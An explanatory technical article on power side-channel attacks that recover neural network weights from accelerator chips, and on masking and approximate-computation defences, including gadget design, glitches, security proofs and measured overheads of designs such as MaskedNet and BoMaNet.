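# Masking and approximate computation as side-channel defences for neural network hardware

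## How does an AI chip leak its weights through power use?

A power side-channel attack recovers secret data from a chip by measuring how much electricity the chip draws while it computes. A side channel is a physical by-product of computation that carries information about the data, such as power use, electromagnetic radiation or timing. Paul Kocher introduced power attacks in the late 1990s against cryptographic hardware, where the secret is a short key. In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues used the method to recover a neural network's weights, which are a long list of numbers. Two defences for neural network hardware are masking, which splits each sensitive number into random parts, and approximate computation, which lets the hardware make small errors or skip operations.

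### Weights and the circuits that use them

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed during inference, when the network is used on changing inputs.

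Most of this work consists of one repeated step, the multiply-accumulate (MAC): multiply an input by a weight and add the product to a running sum. With inputs xᵢ, weights wᵢ and running sum zᵢ, the step is

zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + wᵢ · xᵢ, starting from z₀ = 0.

An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, that contains many MAC units and runs them side by side.

Owners keep weights secret mainly because they are so expensive to produce. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) puts the cost of training models on the scale of GPT-4 at more than $100 million, and a thief who copies the weights gets the result without paying for the training. Stolen weights also help an attacker craft inputs that the network misclassifies, or work out whether a particular record was in the training data, as *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators* (Li, Tiwari and Orshansky, 2021)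 points out.

An attacker can benefit from recovering only part of a network. In simulations for *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) kept the early layers they had recovered and retrained the rest. The more layers they had, the less labelled data they needed to come close to the original's accuracy, and the more often inputs crafted to fool the copy also fooled the original. Encrypting the weights in storage does not prevent the leak, because the chip must decrypt them before an ordinary multiplier can use them.

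### From switching bits to a guess at the weight

A digital chip represents a bit as a high or low voltage on a wire. Changing the bit takes current, because the wire and the transistors attached to it must charge or discharge. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) gives the power spent on switching in CMOS, the technology behind most digital chips, as P = α · C · V² · f, where C is the electrical capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and α the fraction of the time that transistors are switching. The chip's design largely fixes C, V and f, but α varies with the numbers that pass through the circuit, so the chip's power use leaks information about them. An attacker can record this leak by putting a small resistor in the chip's supply line and measuring the voltage across it with an oscilloscope, or by holding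 an electromagnetic probe near the chip. A recording of one inference is called a trace.

Attackers predict a chip's power use with a leakage model, a simple rule that converts a number into predicted power, rather than by simulating every transistor. The Hamming-weight model counts the 1s in the binary form of the number, so 10110010 scores four. If a set of wires starts at zero and then takes on that value, four wires switch. The Hamming-distance model counts the positions in which two numbers differ. It suits a register, a small store inside the chip, when a new value overwrites an old one. Going from 10110010 to 11011001, for example, flips five bits. The choice of model can determine whether an attack succeeds. Li and colleagues recovered three weights from 460,000 traces of a grid of nine MAC units using the Hamming-distance model, but none using the Hamming-weight model.

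Correlation power analysis (CPA) uses such a model to find a weight. The attacker feeds the chip many known inputs and records a power trace for each. For every possible value of the weight, the attacker works out what the chip would have computed, converts that into predicted power, and correlates the predictions with the measurements. The attacker takes the guess with the highest correlation as the weight.

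Suppose a circuit multiplies known inputs by an unknown weight that is 1, 3, 5 or 7. Suppose also that its power draw is 10 units, plus the Hamming weight of the product, plus a little noise. Five measurements might look like this, with the predicted Hamming weights in the columns on the right:

| Input | Measured power | If weight is 1 | If weight is 3 | If weight is 5 | If weight is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
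| 3 | 12.2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 13.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 13.7 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 11 | 12.1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Correlation with power | | −0.44 | 0.99 | −0.68 | 0.28 |

For an input of 5 and a guess of 3, the product is 15, which is 1111 in binary. It has four 1s, so the prediction is 4. The weight is 3. The attacker did not need to know about the constant 10 units, because adding a constant to every measurement does not change the correlation.

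### Why attackers target the running sum

If 6 is also a candidate, no number of traces will separate it from 3. Doubling a binary number shifts its digits one place to the left and puts a zero at the end, so 6 times any input has as many 1s as 3 times that input, and the two guesses lead to identical predictions.

The running sum lets the attacker tell the two weights apart. Suppose the register already held a 1 from an earlier step that the attacker has worked out. For a weight of 3, the sums are 10, 16, 22, 28 and 34, with Hamming weights of 2, 1, 3, 3 and 2. For a weight of 6, the Hamming weights are 3, 5, 4, 5 and 3. Addition carries digits from one column to the next, which changes the bits differently for each guess, and the two sets of predictions now have a correlation of zero.

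Li and colleagues attacked an accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The accelerator was a column of three multiply-accumulate (MAC) units with 8-bit weights, each passing its partial sum to the next. The first unit had no earlier sum to add, so it only multiplied, and correlation power analysis (CPA) failed to find its weight even with 100,000 traces. The power use predicted for many wrong guesses correlated strongly with that predicted for the right one. When they assumed the first weight was known, CPA correctly identified the second and third. They therefore kept the 50 best guesses for the first weight, carried each through the next two units, and chose the combination with the highest correlation at the end. This recovered all three weights from 20,000 traces. They left the exact role of accumulation for later study.

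Using the running sum to recover weights has a drawback when the chip uses floating-point numbers. These formats keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring values widens as the numbers grow. A long running sum tends to become large, and rounding then removes the small difference between the results for one candidate weight and the next. Qaiss and colleagues measured how often a 16-bit weight and an adjacent value gave the same result. This happened for about 25% of inputs with the product alone, rising with the running sum to about 50% at the second weight and close to 100% late in a long sum.

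An network's exact weights are hard to recover from power traces. An attacker can recover the whole key of the standard cipher AES from fewer than ten simulated traces without noise, but 150,000 such traces were not enough to recover every exact weight of a small eight-layer image classifier. Attackers rarely need the exact weights, though, and about 5,000 noise-free traces were enough to produce a copy as accurate as the original.

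### What the attacker has to have

CPA works through a network in order. The attacker recovers the first weight, uses it to compute the running sum that the second weight will change, and continues to the end of the layer. The attacker then uses the recovered layer to compute the inputs to the next. This requires knowing the network's inputs and its architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. Published attacks generally assume both. Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020), in *MaskedNet*, also assume that the attacker knows how the hardware schedules its operations, and treat only the trained parameters as secret. That is a reasonable assumption for a defender, since designs become public and keeping them secret is unreliable protection. Many attackers can also choose the inputs. The attacker does not need to see the network's outputs.

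The attacker usually has physical access to the device. Horváth, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) note in *Kraken* that researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on microcontrollers, FPGAs and graphics chips. Smart cameras, drones and cars are natural targets because the device's owner may be the attacker. But physical access is not always necessary. When several customers share an FPGA in a data centre, one of them can load a circuit that senses another's power use (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025, *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*). Some processors also report their energy use to software, as Intel's do through the RAPL interface. Qaiss and colleagues doubt that such built-in counters are fine-grained enough to reveal weights, as opposed to the network's architecture.

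A stronger attacker also owns a second device of the same type and can load it with chosen weights to learn how each value appears in a power trace. This step is called profiling. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 profiling traces from a microcontroller and then attacked a network with unknown weights. They recovered one 32-bit weight exactly, with a 99% success rate from 171 attack traces. This was the first weight in the first layer, which is the easiest to reach, and they used the same physical board for profiling and attack, so they did not have to deal with differences between chips. The result shows how much a low trace count can depend on earlier profiling.

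### Noise and the number of traces

Real power traces also contain noise from other circuits switching at the same moment, the clock and the measuring equipment. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the data-dependent part of a trace divided by the variance of the noise. It largely determines how many traces an attack needs to find the secret value, a number called the traces to disclosure.

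The relationship follows from the correlation itself. If the leakage model is right, the correct guess has a correlation ρ with the traces, where

ρ² = SNR / (1 + SNR).

With N traces, chance alone produces correlations of around 1/√N. For the correct guess to stand out by a factor of k, ρ has to exceed k/√N, which means

N ≈ k² · (1 + SNR) / SNR.

When the SNR is small, the number of traces needed is close to k²/SNR. With k = 4, an SNR of 0.01 requires about 1,600 traces and an SNR of 0.001 about 16,000. Small correlations are normal in practice. In the three-unit column that Li and colleagues broke, the switching predicted from the correct weights had a correlation of only 0.063 with the traces, so it explained about 0.4% of their variance.

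Any defence that lowers the signal or raises the noise without splitting the data is called hiding. Its protection is limited because, by the formula, cutting the SNR to a tenth makes the attacker collect ten times as many traces, which may take only hours on a device that runs many inferences per second.

The rule applies to a single value and a correct leakage model. Whole networks follow it only loosely. Qaiss and colleagues added random noise to their simulated traces and counted how many they needed to make a working copy of their small classifier. They needed about 200,000 traces when the noise had a standard deviation of 4 bits, and about 400,000 at 8 bits. Doubling the standard deviation quarters the SNR, so the rule predicts a fourfold increase, but the count only doubled. At 16 bits, even 800,000 traces were too few. A copy can work well with many slightly wrong weights, which may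 be why the number of traces it needs does not follow the rule for a single weight. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that recovering a whole deep network exactly under realistic noise is still an open problem.

### The leakage test

Mounting every possible attack on a new chip would take too long, so designers often run a leakage test instead. The most common is test vector leakage assessment (TVLA). The tester records one group of traces while the chip processes the same fixed input over and over, and another while it processes random inputs. At each instant in the trace, Welch's t-test compares the two averages:

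t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m is the average of a group, s² its variance and n its number of traces. By convention, a t-value beyond 4.5 in either direction indicates a leak.

Passing does not prove that a chip is secure, partly because t grows with the square root of the number of traces. Suppose the averages differ by one hundredth of the noise's standard deviation. With 100,000 traces in each group, t is about 2.2 and the chip passes, but with 405,000 in each group t reaches 4.5 and it fails. A pass therefore means little without the trace count. The basic test also compares only averages, one instant at a time, so it can miss a leak that appears when an attacker combines two instants. A failure shows that the power draw depends on the input, not that anyone can extract the weights. An attacker still has to turn that dependence into a correct guess.

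### The attack on MaskedNet's unprotected baseline

Dubey and colleagues, whose work is one of the standard references in this field, attacked their own unprotected FPGA accelerator before designing a defence. It ran a binarised neural network, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, to classify handwritten digits. The network had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. In the first layer, multiplying a pixel by a weight either keeps or flips the pixel's sign. An adder tree then sums the results in ten stages, adding numbers in pairs, then adding the pair sums, and so on, while registers hold the intermediate sums.

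Their attack targeted the registers of the second stage. Each register holds the sum of four pixels, with each pixel's sign kept or flipped by one weight, so there are only 16 weight combinations to try. They predicted the power from the Hamming distance between successive register values, which is the number of bits that differ. The correct combination stood out with 99.99% confidence after roughly 40,000 to 45,000 traces, and *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, also gives 45,000. The wrong guess with all four signs reversed stood out as well, because negating a binary number flips nearly all its bits, so negating both successive values hardly changes the Hamming distance between them.

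Dubey and colleagues give a much lower figure of 200 traces for the unprotected implementation in their abstract. They got it by attacking their masked design with its random number generator switched off, so that the masks no longer hid anything. They argue that its security then equals that of an unmasked design. This is a fair check that their equipment could detect a leak, but the circuit still had the masked design's structure and timing, which differ from those of an unmasked one. For the plain adder tree, the measured figure is the one in the tens of thousands. Both figures come from a low-noise board that favours the attacker, and Dubey and colleagues expect every attack to need more traces in the field.

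### Two kinds of defence

Masking breaks the link between the secret and any single value in the circuit. The hardware splits a sensitive number a into shares, for example a random number r and the difference a − r, and computes on each share separately. In a sound design, neither share alone reveals anything about a, so the attacker has to combine noisy measurements of both. Standaert (2016), in *Introduction to Side-Channel Analysis*, therefore describes masking as "noise amplification". Masking has a security proof under stated assumptions, but it multiplies the amount of computation required.

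Approximate computation leaves each number whole but makes the arithmetic inexact or incomplete. In *MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025), the chip randomly skips operations during inference. According to *Double Strike* (2026), the technique skips weights that contribute little to the network's accuracy and adapts pruning, which designers normally use to improve performance. These defences add little overhead, but they can change the network's outputs and have no security proof comparable to that of masking.

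## How does masking hide the numbers a chip works on?

Correlation power analysis (CPA) requires an intermediate value that the attacker can predict for each guess at the weight. A well-masked circuit computes only on random shares, so the attacker cannot predict any single value in it this way.

### Splitting a number into shares

Designers split numbers in two ways. Arithmetic masking uses addition that wraps around at a fixed limit, usually a power of two. For a k-bit number x,

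x = x₁ + x₂ mod 2ᵏ.

Boolean masking uses XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ:

x = x₁ ⊕ x₂.

In both cases, the hardware draws x₁ from a random number generator, with every value equally likely, and computes x₂ from x and x₁. To split the 8-bit number 100 arithmetically, it might draw x₁ = 200. Then x₂ is 100 − 200 = −100, which wraps around modulo 256 to 156. The Boolean version with the same random number gives x₂ = 172, since 01100100 ⊕ 11001000 = 10101100.

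An attacker who sees only one of the two shares learns nothing about x. The first share is just a random number. Suppose the second share is 156. If x is 100, the random number must have been 200, and if x is 30, it must have been 130. Each possible x matches exactly one random number, and all 256 random numbers were equally likely, so seeing 156 doesn't make any value of x more or less likely than it was before.

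Without the wrap-around, the sign of the result would leak information about x. Subtracting a random number from 0 to 255 would give a negative result 61% of the time if x were 100, and 88% of the time if x were 30. MaskedNet's ordinary integer additions had this weakness. *ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) removed it by redesigning a binarised network so that all its sums wrap around at 2¹⁵.

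A power trace records both shares at once if the chip handles them at the same moment, but their average total does not depend on x. For a single bit with Boolean shares, the shares are 00 or 11 if x is 0, which gives zero or two 1s, and 01 or 10 if x is 1, which always gives one. The average is one in both cases, so an attack that compares averages fails. The variance differs, though, and an attacker can compare variances instead, which takes many more traces when the measurements are noisy. The masking order is the largest number of intermediate values an attacker can combine without learning anything about x. Order d requires at least d + 1 shares, so two shares give first-order security at best.

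### Weighted sums

Suppose a neuron has inputs of 100 and 30 with weights of +1 and −1, and the chip works modulo 256. It splits 100 into 200 and 156, and 30 into 17 and 13, and then computes the weighted sum separately on each set of shares:

| | First share | Second share | Recombined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input with weight +1 | 200 | 156 | 100 |
| Input with weight −1 | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Weighted sum | 183 | 143 | 70 |

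The share sums, 183 and 143, add up to 326, which wraps around to 70, the correct answer. The method works for any number of inputs because

Σ wᵢxᵢ = Σ wᵢxᵢ₁ + Σ wᵢxᵢ₂ mod 2ᵏ.

A circuit can carry out linear operations on each share separately, so masking them takes few extra resources. The chip needs a second adder, or twice the time on one adder, but no random numbers beyond those that split the inputs. It adds the bias to one share only. Convolutions, which image networks use to scan a picture with a small grid of weights, are also weighted sums and need no further measures. *Fresh Masking Makes NTT Pipelines Composable* (2026), on hardware for cryptography, makes the same distinction: a linear step leaves the shares uniformly random, but extracting a carry or multiplying two masked numbers may not.

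In this example the chip splits the inputs, although the weights are the secret. ModuloNET does the same. An attacker may know a pixel p, but not the share p − r that the chip multiplies, and so cannot predict the product. The first adder receives p − r if the weight is +1 and r − p if it is −1. Both are uniformly random, so the values on the wires have the same distribution for either weight. The weight stays unmasked. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that this could matter in a profiling attack, but exclude such attacks from their threat model.

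The argument also depends on the weights being +1 or −1. If a weight were 2, the last bit of each product would be 0 whatever the input, because twice a random byte is always even, and this would reveal something about the weight. Splitting the weights into shares as well would prevent this leak, but each product would then multiply two shared numbers, which is not a linear operation.

### Signs, comparisons and the highest score

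Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Signed 8-bit arithmetic uses the values from 128 to 255 to represent −128 to −1, so the shares 183 and 143 stand for −73 and −113. Applying ReLU to each share gives 0 and 0, which recombine to 0 instead of the correct answer, 70.

The difficulty lies in the sign, which is the top bit of the number. The shares 183 and 143 both have a top bit of 1, but 70 has a top bit of 0. The shares 200 and 126 also encode 70, and their top bits are 1 and 0. To find the sign, the circuit has to know whether the lower bits produce a carry when it adds the shares. If a and b are the bits in one column and c is the carry coming in, the carry going out is

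ab ⊕ bc ⊕ ca,

where ab means a AND b, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. The circuit can apply XOR to each Boolean share separately, but AND mixes the shares. Each column has three ANDs, so one 15-bit addition on Boolean shares uses 45 fresh random bits, and the same addition on arithmetic shares uses none.

*BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) uses Boolean shares throughout, so a single kind of masked gate can protect the whole network. ModuloNET uses arithmetic shares for the weighted sums and converts to Boolean shares for the rest. In a binarised network, the activation is the inverted top bit of the sum, so ModuloNET's activation circuit computes only the carries that lead to that bit. It combines neighbouring columns in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the word length. The result is a single bit in two Boolean shares, which another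 circuit converts to 15-bit arithmetic shares for the next layer. A careless conversion could expose the bit, so this step needs its own security argument.

The output layer finds the class with the highest score, an operation called argmax. BoMaNet's circuit goes through the ten scores and subtracts each from the highest so far. If the result is negative, a masked switch replaces the old maximum and its label with the new ones. ModuloNET compares two scores bit by bit. The larger score has a 1 at the highest bit position where the two differ, and a tree of masked ANDs can find that position. Even the winning label stays in shares, so that attackers cannot work backwards from a known output.

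### A masked AND gate

Let a and b be secret bits with Boolean shares a₁, a₂ and b₁, b₂. Multiplying out gives four partial products:

ab = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂.

The gate has to gather these into two output shares. Using a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ as one of them would leak, because it equals a₁b. That is always 0 when b is 0, but is 1 half the time when b is 1. A fresh random bit r solves the problem:

c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ (a₁b₂ ⊕ r)

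c₂ = a₂b₂ ⊕ (a₂b₁ ⊕ r).

The two copies of r cancel when the shares recombine. For example, let a be 1 with shares 1 and 0, let b be 1 with shares 0 and 1, and let r be 1. Only the product a₁b₂ is 1, so c₁ is 0 and c₂ is 1. They recombine to 1, the correct value of 1 AND 1.

A gadget is a small circuit that carries out one operation on shares without recombining them. The term goes back to *Private Circuits* (Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, 2003), which showed how to protect any digital circuit by rebuilding it from masked AND and NOT gates. The masked NOT inverts just one share. Since AND and NOT are enough to build any logic circuit, the method covers a neural network as well as a cipher.

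The AND gadget is safe only if its two inputs have independent shares. If a circuit feeds the same shared bit a into both inputs, the partial product a₁b₂ becomes a₁a₂. This is 1 only if both shares are 1, in which case a is 0, so a 1 on that wire reveals the secret. The standard remedy is to refresh one input by XORing the same new random bit into both its shares, which changes the shares but not the value.

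### Why the cost grows with the square of the order

Gross, Mangard and Korak extended this kind of gate to any order d in *An Efficient Side-Channel Protected AES Implementation with Arbitrary Protection Order*. In their scheme, domain-oriented masking (DOM), each value has d + 1 shares, and each share belongs to a separate part of the circuit, called its domain. A product such as a₁b₂ combines shares from two domains, so the gate XORs it with a fresh random bit before adding it to either domain. A product such as a₁b₁ stays inside one domain and doesn't need this step.

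With d + 1 shares for each input, a multiplication has (d + 1)² partial products, of which d(d + 1) cross between domains. The crossing products come in pairs, such as a₁b₂ and a₂b₁. The two products in each pair can share one random bit because they end up in different domains, so the gate needs d(d + 1)/2 random bits. In *Reconciling d + 1 Masking in Hardware and Software*, Gross and Mangard later cut this to about half at high orders by reusing random bits more.

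| Order d | Shares per value | Partial products | Random bits in DOM | Random bits in Gross and Mangard's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| 15 | 16 | 256 | 120 | 64 |

The work needed for linear operations grows in proportion to the number of shares, but the work for multiplications grows with its square and soon makes up most of the total. Ishai and colleagues had found the same quadratic growth, showing that protecting a circuit of n gates against an attacker who reads t wires takes on the order of n · t² gates. The benefit, as Gross and Mangard note, is that attacking a circuit secure at order d through noisy traces becomes exponentially harder as d rises. BoMaNet and ModuloNET both use only first-order masking.

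### Glitches

So far, we have assumed that each wire has one value per clock cycle. In a real circuit, signals reach a gate at slightly different times, so its output may switch several times before it settles. These brief unwanted transitions, called glitches, draw power like any other switching.

BoMaNet's masked AND gate is an older design, the Trichina gate, that can leak if its inputs arrive in the wrong order. It XORs the partial products onto a random bit r one after another, so every intermediate result is meant to contain r. But if r arrives late, one of the XOR gates briefly outputs a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂, which equals a₁b and leaks b. Designers have little control over the arrival order, because it depends on where the design software places the gates and how long the wires are.

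One way to limit leakage from glitches is to add registers. A register passes on its input only when the clock ticks, by which time the signals have settled. Dubey and colleagues put flip-flops, which are one-bit registers, in front of the Trichina gate's XORs. They left out only one, at an XOR where a glitch cannot bring together two shares of the same bit. They also had to turn off the design software's optimisations for the masked parts, because the software could undo the protection by merging logic or moving registers.

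The extra registers make each operation take longer. BoMaNet's 20-bit masked adder takes 100 clock cycles to produce a sum, but it is pipelined, so it can start a new addition every cycle. A neuron cannot add its next product until the previous sum is ready, so the chip rotates through 101 neurons to keep the adder busy.

To test the gate, Dubey and colleagues ran 32 copies of it with the same inputs, because a single copy gave too weak a signal to show any leak even after 10 million traces. With 500,000 traces, the ordinary leakage test, which compares averages, detected no leak, while a second-order version detected a clear one, as expected for a gate with two shares. Dubey and colleagues describe the registers as a practical way to reduce glitch leakage, and point to other methods with stronger guarantees.

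Domain-oriented masking (DOM) needs a register only just after the gate XORs the cross-domain products with their random bits. The final XOR can still glitch, but every cross-domain product has already been masked with a random bit.

Threshold implementations block the leak through the way they divide up the logic. Nikova, Rijmen and Schläffer, in *Secure Hardware Implementation of Non-Linear Functions in the Presence of Glitches*, describe how to split a function into blocks so that each block lacks at least one share of every input. However the signals inside a block happen to arrive, they cannot combine into the secret. For an AND gate with three shares per input, the blocks are

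c₁ = a₂b₂ ⊕ a₂b₃ ⊕ a₃b₂

c₂ = a₃b₃ ⊕ a₃b₁ ⊕ a₁b₃

c₃ = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁.

The first block never receives a₁ or b₁, the second never receives a₂ or b₂, and the third never receives a₃ or b₃. Any non-linear function needs at least three shares to be split this way, even at first order. In general, order d takes td + 1 shares, where t is the largest number of inputs that the function multiplies together. DOM takes only d + 1, and ModuloNET uses it partly because it needs fewer shares.

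The output shares must also be uniformly random, because the next block relies on that, but this AND gate's shares are not. If a and b are both 0, there are 16 equally likely ways to share them. The output shares should take each of the four patterns that encode 0 (000, 011, 101 and 110) four times, but 000 comes up seven times and the others three times each. Nikova and colleagues checked every correction they could add without breaking the other rules, and proved that no non-linear gate with two inputs has a uniform version with three shares. They did find uniform three-share versions of all 112 three-input functions that multiply inputs in pairs but never all three together. A designer can also make the AND gate's output uniform by XORing in the shares of another, independently masked bit.

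### What the security proofs cover

Ishai and colleagues also introduced the probing model, the usual basis for proofs about masking. In this model, the attacker chooses any t wires in the circuit and reads their exact values. *Probing Model* (Cassiers, 2023) defines a circuit as t-probing secure if those values, taken together, are independent of any secret. One way to prove this is to show that readings with the same statistics can be generated from random numbers alone, without the secret.

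A single probe on the two-share AND gadget reveals nothing about the secrets a and b. Each input share is random on its own. Each partial product combines one share of a with one share of b, so its value is independent of both secrets. Any sum that brings together two shares of the same secret also includes the random bit r, which makes the sum random too.

A real attacker gets a noisy view of the whole chip, rather than an exact view of a few wires. Probing security still carries over to noisy measurements if there is enough noise and the wires leak independently of one another, according to *Glitch-Resistant Masking Revisited* (Moos, Moradi and colleagues, 2019). Cassiers writes that the guaranteed security falls quickly as the circuit grows, and is much lower than researchers observe in practice. This is a bigger problem for a neural network than for a cipher, because one inference can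 involve millions of operations. The proofs also assume that the circuit that first splits the secrets does not leak.

Glitches break the assumption of independent leakage, because a single wire may briefly depend on several values. *Composable Masking Schemes in the Presence of Physical Defaults* (2018) therefore proposed the robust probing model, which gives the attacker more powerful probes. *Controller Datapath Aware Verification of Masked Hardware Generated via High Level Synthesis* (2026) explains that a glitch-extended probe reveals every signal that feeds into the chosen wire, back to the last register. In the AND gadget without a register, such a probe on c₁ reveals a₁, b₁, b₂ and r, and the attacker can XOR b₁ and b₂ to get b. With DOM's register, the probe reveals only a₁, b₁ and the stored bit a₁b₂ ⊕ r, which r keeps random.

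Registers can also leak through transitions, when one value overwrites another. If the chip stores 200 and then writes the other Boolean share, 172, into the same register, the bits that flip are the 1s in the binary form of the secret, 100. *aLEAKator* (2025), which presents a tool for checking masked hardware and software, describes versions of the robust model that include glitches, transitions or both.

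A claim that a design has a security proof is therefore incomplete without the model that the proof assumes. The machine-checked proofs in *Fresh Masking Makes NTT Pipelines Composable* cover the original probing model but not glitches or transitions. In ModuloNET, the proofs cover glitches for the weighted sums, activation function and comparator, but not for the circuits that convert between arithmetic and Boolean shares. Dubey and colleagues say that a designer could replace those circuits with glitch-resistant versions from earlier work.

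### Joining gadgets together

A network contains too many gates to check every combination of wires, so designers prove small gadgets secure and then connect them. Gadgets are composable if connecting them always produces a secure circuit. Probing security alone does not make gadgets composable.

Moos and colleagues give an example from Gross and Mangard's second-order scheme, where the attacker has two probes. One gadget multiplies a shared bit b by a random shared bit x to get a, and a second gadget then multiplies a by b. The attacker reads one random bit inside the first gadget and the partial product a₁b₃ inside the second. The share a₁ contains b₁ and b₂, hidden by that same random bit, so the two readings together depend on all three shares of b. Over 32 equally likely cases, the four possible pairs of readings come up 12, 12, 4 and 4 times if b is 0, but 14, 10, 2 and 6 times if b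 is 1. Because the scheme saves random bits, its gadgets are not always secure when combined. Moos and colleagues note that the problem does not appear as directly in the cipher Gross and Mangard built, because it rarely multiplies values related in this way.

Stricter definitions rule out such cases. Under strong non-interference, an attacker learns no more shares of each input than the number of wires they read inside the gadget, even if they also read some of its outputs. Probe-isolating non-interference (PINI) lets designers connect gadgets in any way, provided that all of them meet this definition.

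Designers have to deal with glitches and composition together. Moos and colleagues show that a glitch-resistant gadget followed by a strong refresh can still be insecure in a larger circuit, wherever the designer puts the registers. ModuloNET's DOM gates therefore have an extra output register. Without it, a glitch-extended probe in the next gadget could observe a₁b₁, which has no random bit of its own.

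Newer gadgets have composability built in. *MaskedHLS* (2024) describes two of them. HPC1 is a DOM gate that refreshes one input before multiplying. COMAR needs six random bits, but every two-input COMAR AND gate in a circuit can use the same six. *Hardware Private Cubic Circuits* (Reiter and Moradi, 2026) presents a PINI gadget that multiplies three masked values in one clock cycle with any number of shares. Earlier PINI gadgets that worked at any order could multiply only two values at a time. For single bits with two shares, the new gadget needs half as many fresh random bits as the previous best and takes up a similar area.

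## What does masking cost in area, time, energy and random bits?

Masking makes a single AND gate several times larger, but a whole accelerator grows by a smaller factor because its memory and control logic need little masking. Researchers have measured the overhead by building masked accelerators and comparing each with an unmasked version.

Most of these designs run on FPGAs, where area is the number of flip-flops and lookup tables (LUTs) used. A LUT is a small memory that can implement any logic function of a few inputs.

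### Two passes through one adder tree

Dubey and colleagues based MaskedNet on the parallel digit classifier they had attacked, which runs on a Kintex-7 FPGA. They sent the two sets of shares through the same adder tree in turn rather than building a second one. An inference took 7,248 clock cycles, 2.3 times the original 3,192.

The number of LUTs rose from 20,296 to 55,508 (2.7 times) and the number of flip-flops from 18,733 to 33,290 (1.8 times). The combined total rose 2.3 times, which matches the area figure in the abstract. The abstract also gives 2.8 times the latency, but the cycle counts don't support that figure.

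Most of the new LUTs are in the activation function and the conversion between share types. A chain of 19 LUTs finds the sign of a masked sum by working out the carries one column at a time, using a fresh random bit for each. The result is in Boolean shares, which the adder tree can't use, so 512 more circuits convert the activations back to arithmetic shares. The extra flip-flops store random numbers, the second share of each activation, and the results of the first pass while the second runs.

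MaskedNet is only partly masked. Its sums are ordinary integers, whose sign leaks, and the hardware hides the sign bit instead of masking it. The circuit computes the bit and its opposite side by side and resets both to 0 before each computation, so exactly one of the two wires should switch every time. Correlation power analysis (CPA) failed against the protected design with 100,000 traces, but a test on the hidden sign bit distinguished 0 from 1 after about 40,000.

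### A Boolean adder and the registers around it

BoMaNet masks every operation, and Dubey and colleagues tested it with 2 million traces. It runs a similar network, with 1,010 neurons in each hidden layer, on a smaller Spartan-6 FPGA. The unmasked version is small and slow because it has a single adder that does one addition per cycle. It uses 1,833 LUTs and 1,125 flip-flops, and an inference takes about 2.85 million cycles. Masking increases the total area 5.9 times, to 9,833 LUTs and 7,624 flip-flops, but an inference takes only 3.5% longer.

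Masking increases the adder from 10 LUTs to 954, but this accounts for only 12% of the added LUTs. The random-number generators account for another 14%, and about two thirds are used to store and select the 101 unfinished sums that keep the slow adder busy. If the chip instead waited for each addition to finish before starting the next, 784 additions would take 79,184 cycles, a slowdown of 101 times. Dubey and colleagues give the slowdown as 784 times, which doesn't match their own cycle counts. The activation function adds almost nothing, because with Boolean shares the sign is already a separate bit and the chip only has to invert one share of it.

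Testing also takes a lot of time and storage. One inference lasts 122 milliseconds and produces 15 million samples. Recording 2 million traces took a week and filled 28 terabytes, and computing one leakage plot took three days. At that rate, recording the 100 million traces that researchers have used to test masked AES would take about a year. The t-values stayed within the limit of 4.5 except at the start, when the chip loads the input pixels, which the attacker already knows.

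The long delay of the adder is what makes all the extra storage necessary, so Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021), in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, tried a faster one. In BoMaNet's ripple-carry adder, each column waits for the carry from the column before. The Kogge–Stone adder computes two bits for every column at the same time. The "generate" bit, g = ab, is 1 if the column produces a carry by itself. The "propagate" bit, p = a ⊕ b, is 1 if the column would pass on a carry that reaches it. For a lower column 1 and an upper column 2, the bits for the pair are

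G = g₂ ⊕ p₂g₁ and P = p₂p₁.

Pairs then combine into fours, fours into eights, and so on, which covers 20 columns in five rounds. This cut the adder's delay from 100 cycles to 31, so the chip needs to keep only 32 sums in progress. The LUTs changed as follows:

| Part of the design | LUTs with ripple-carry adder | LUTs with Kogge–Stone adder |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and selection of unfinished sums | 5,486 | 1,792 |
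| Random-number generators | 1,188 | 3,112 |
| Masked adder | 929 | 1,572 |
| Whole design | 9,818 | 8,740 |

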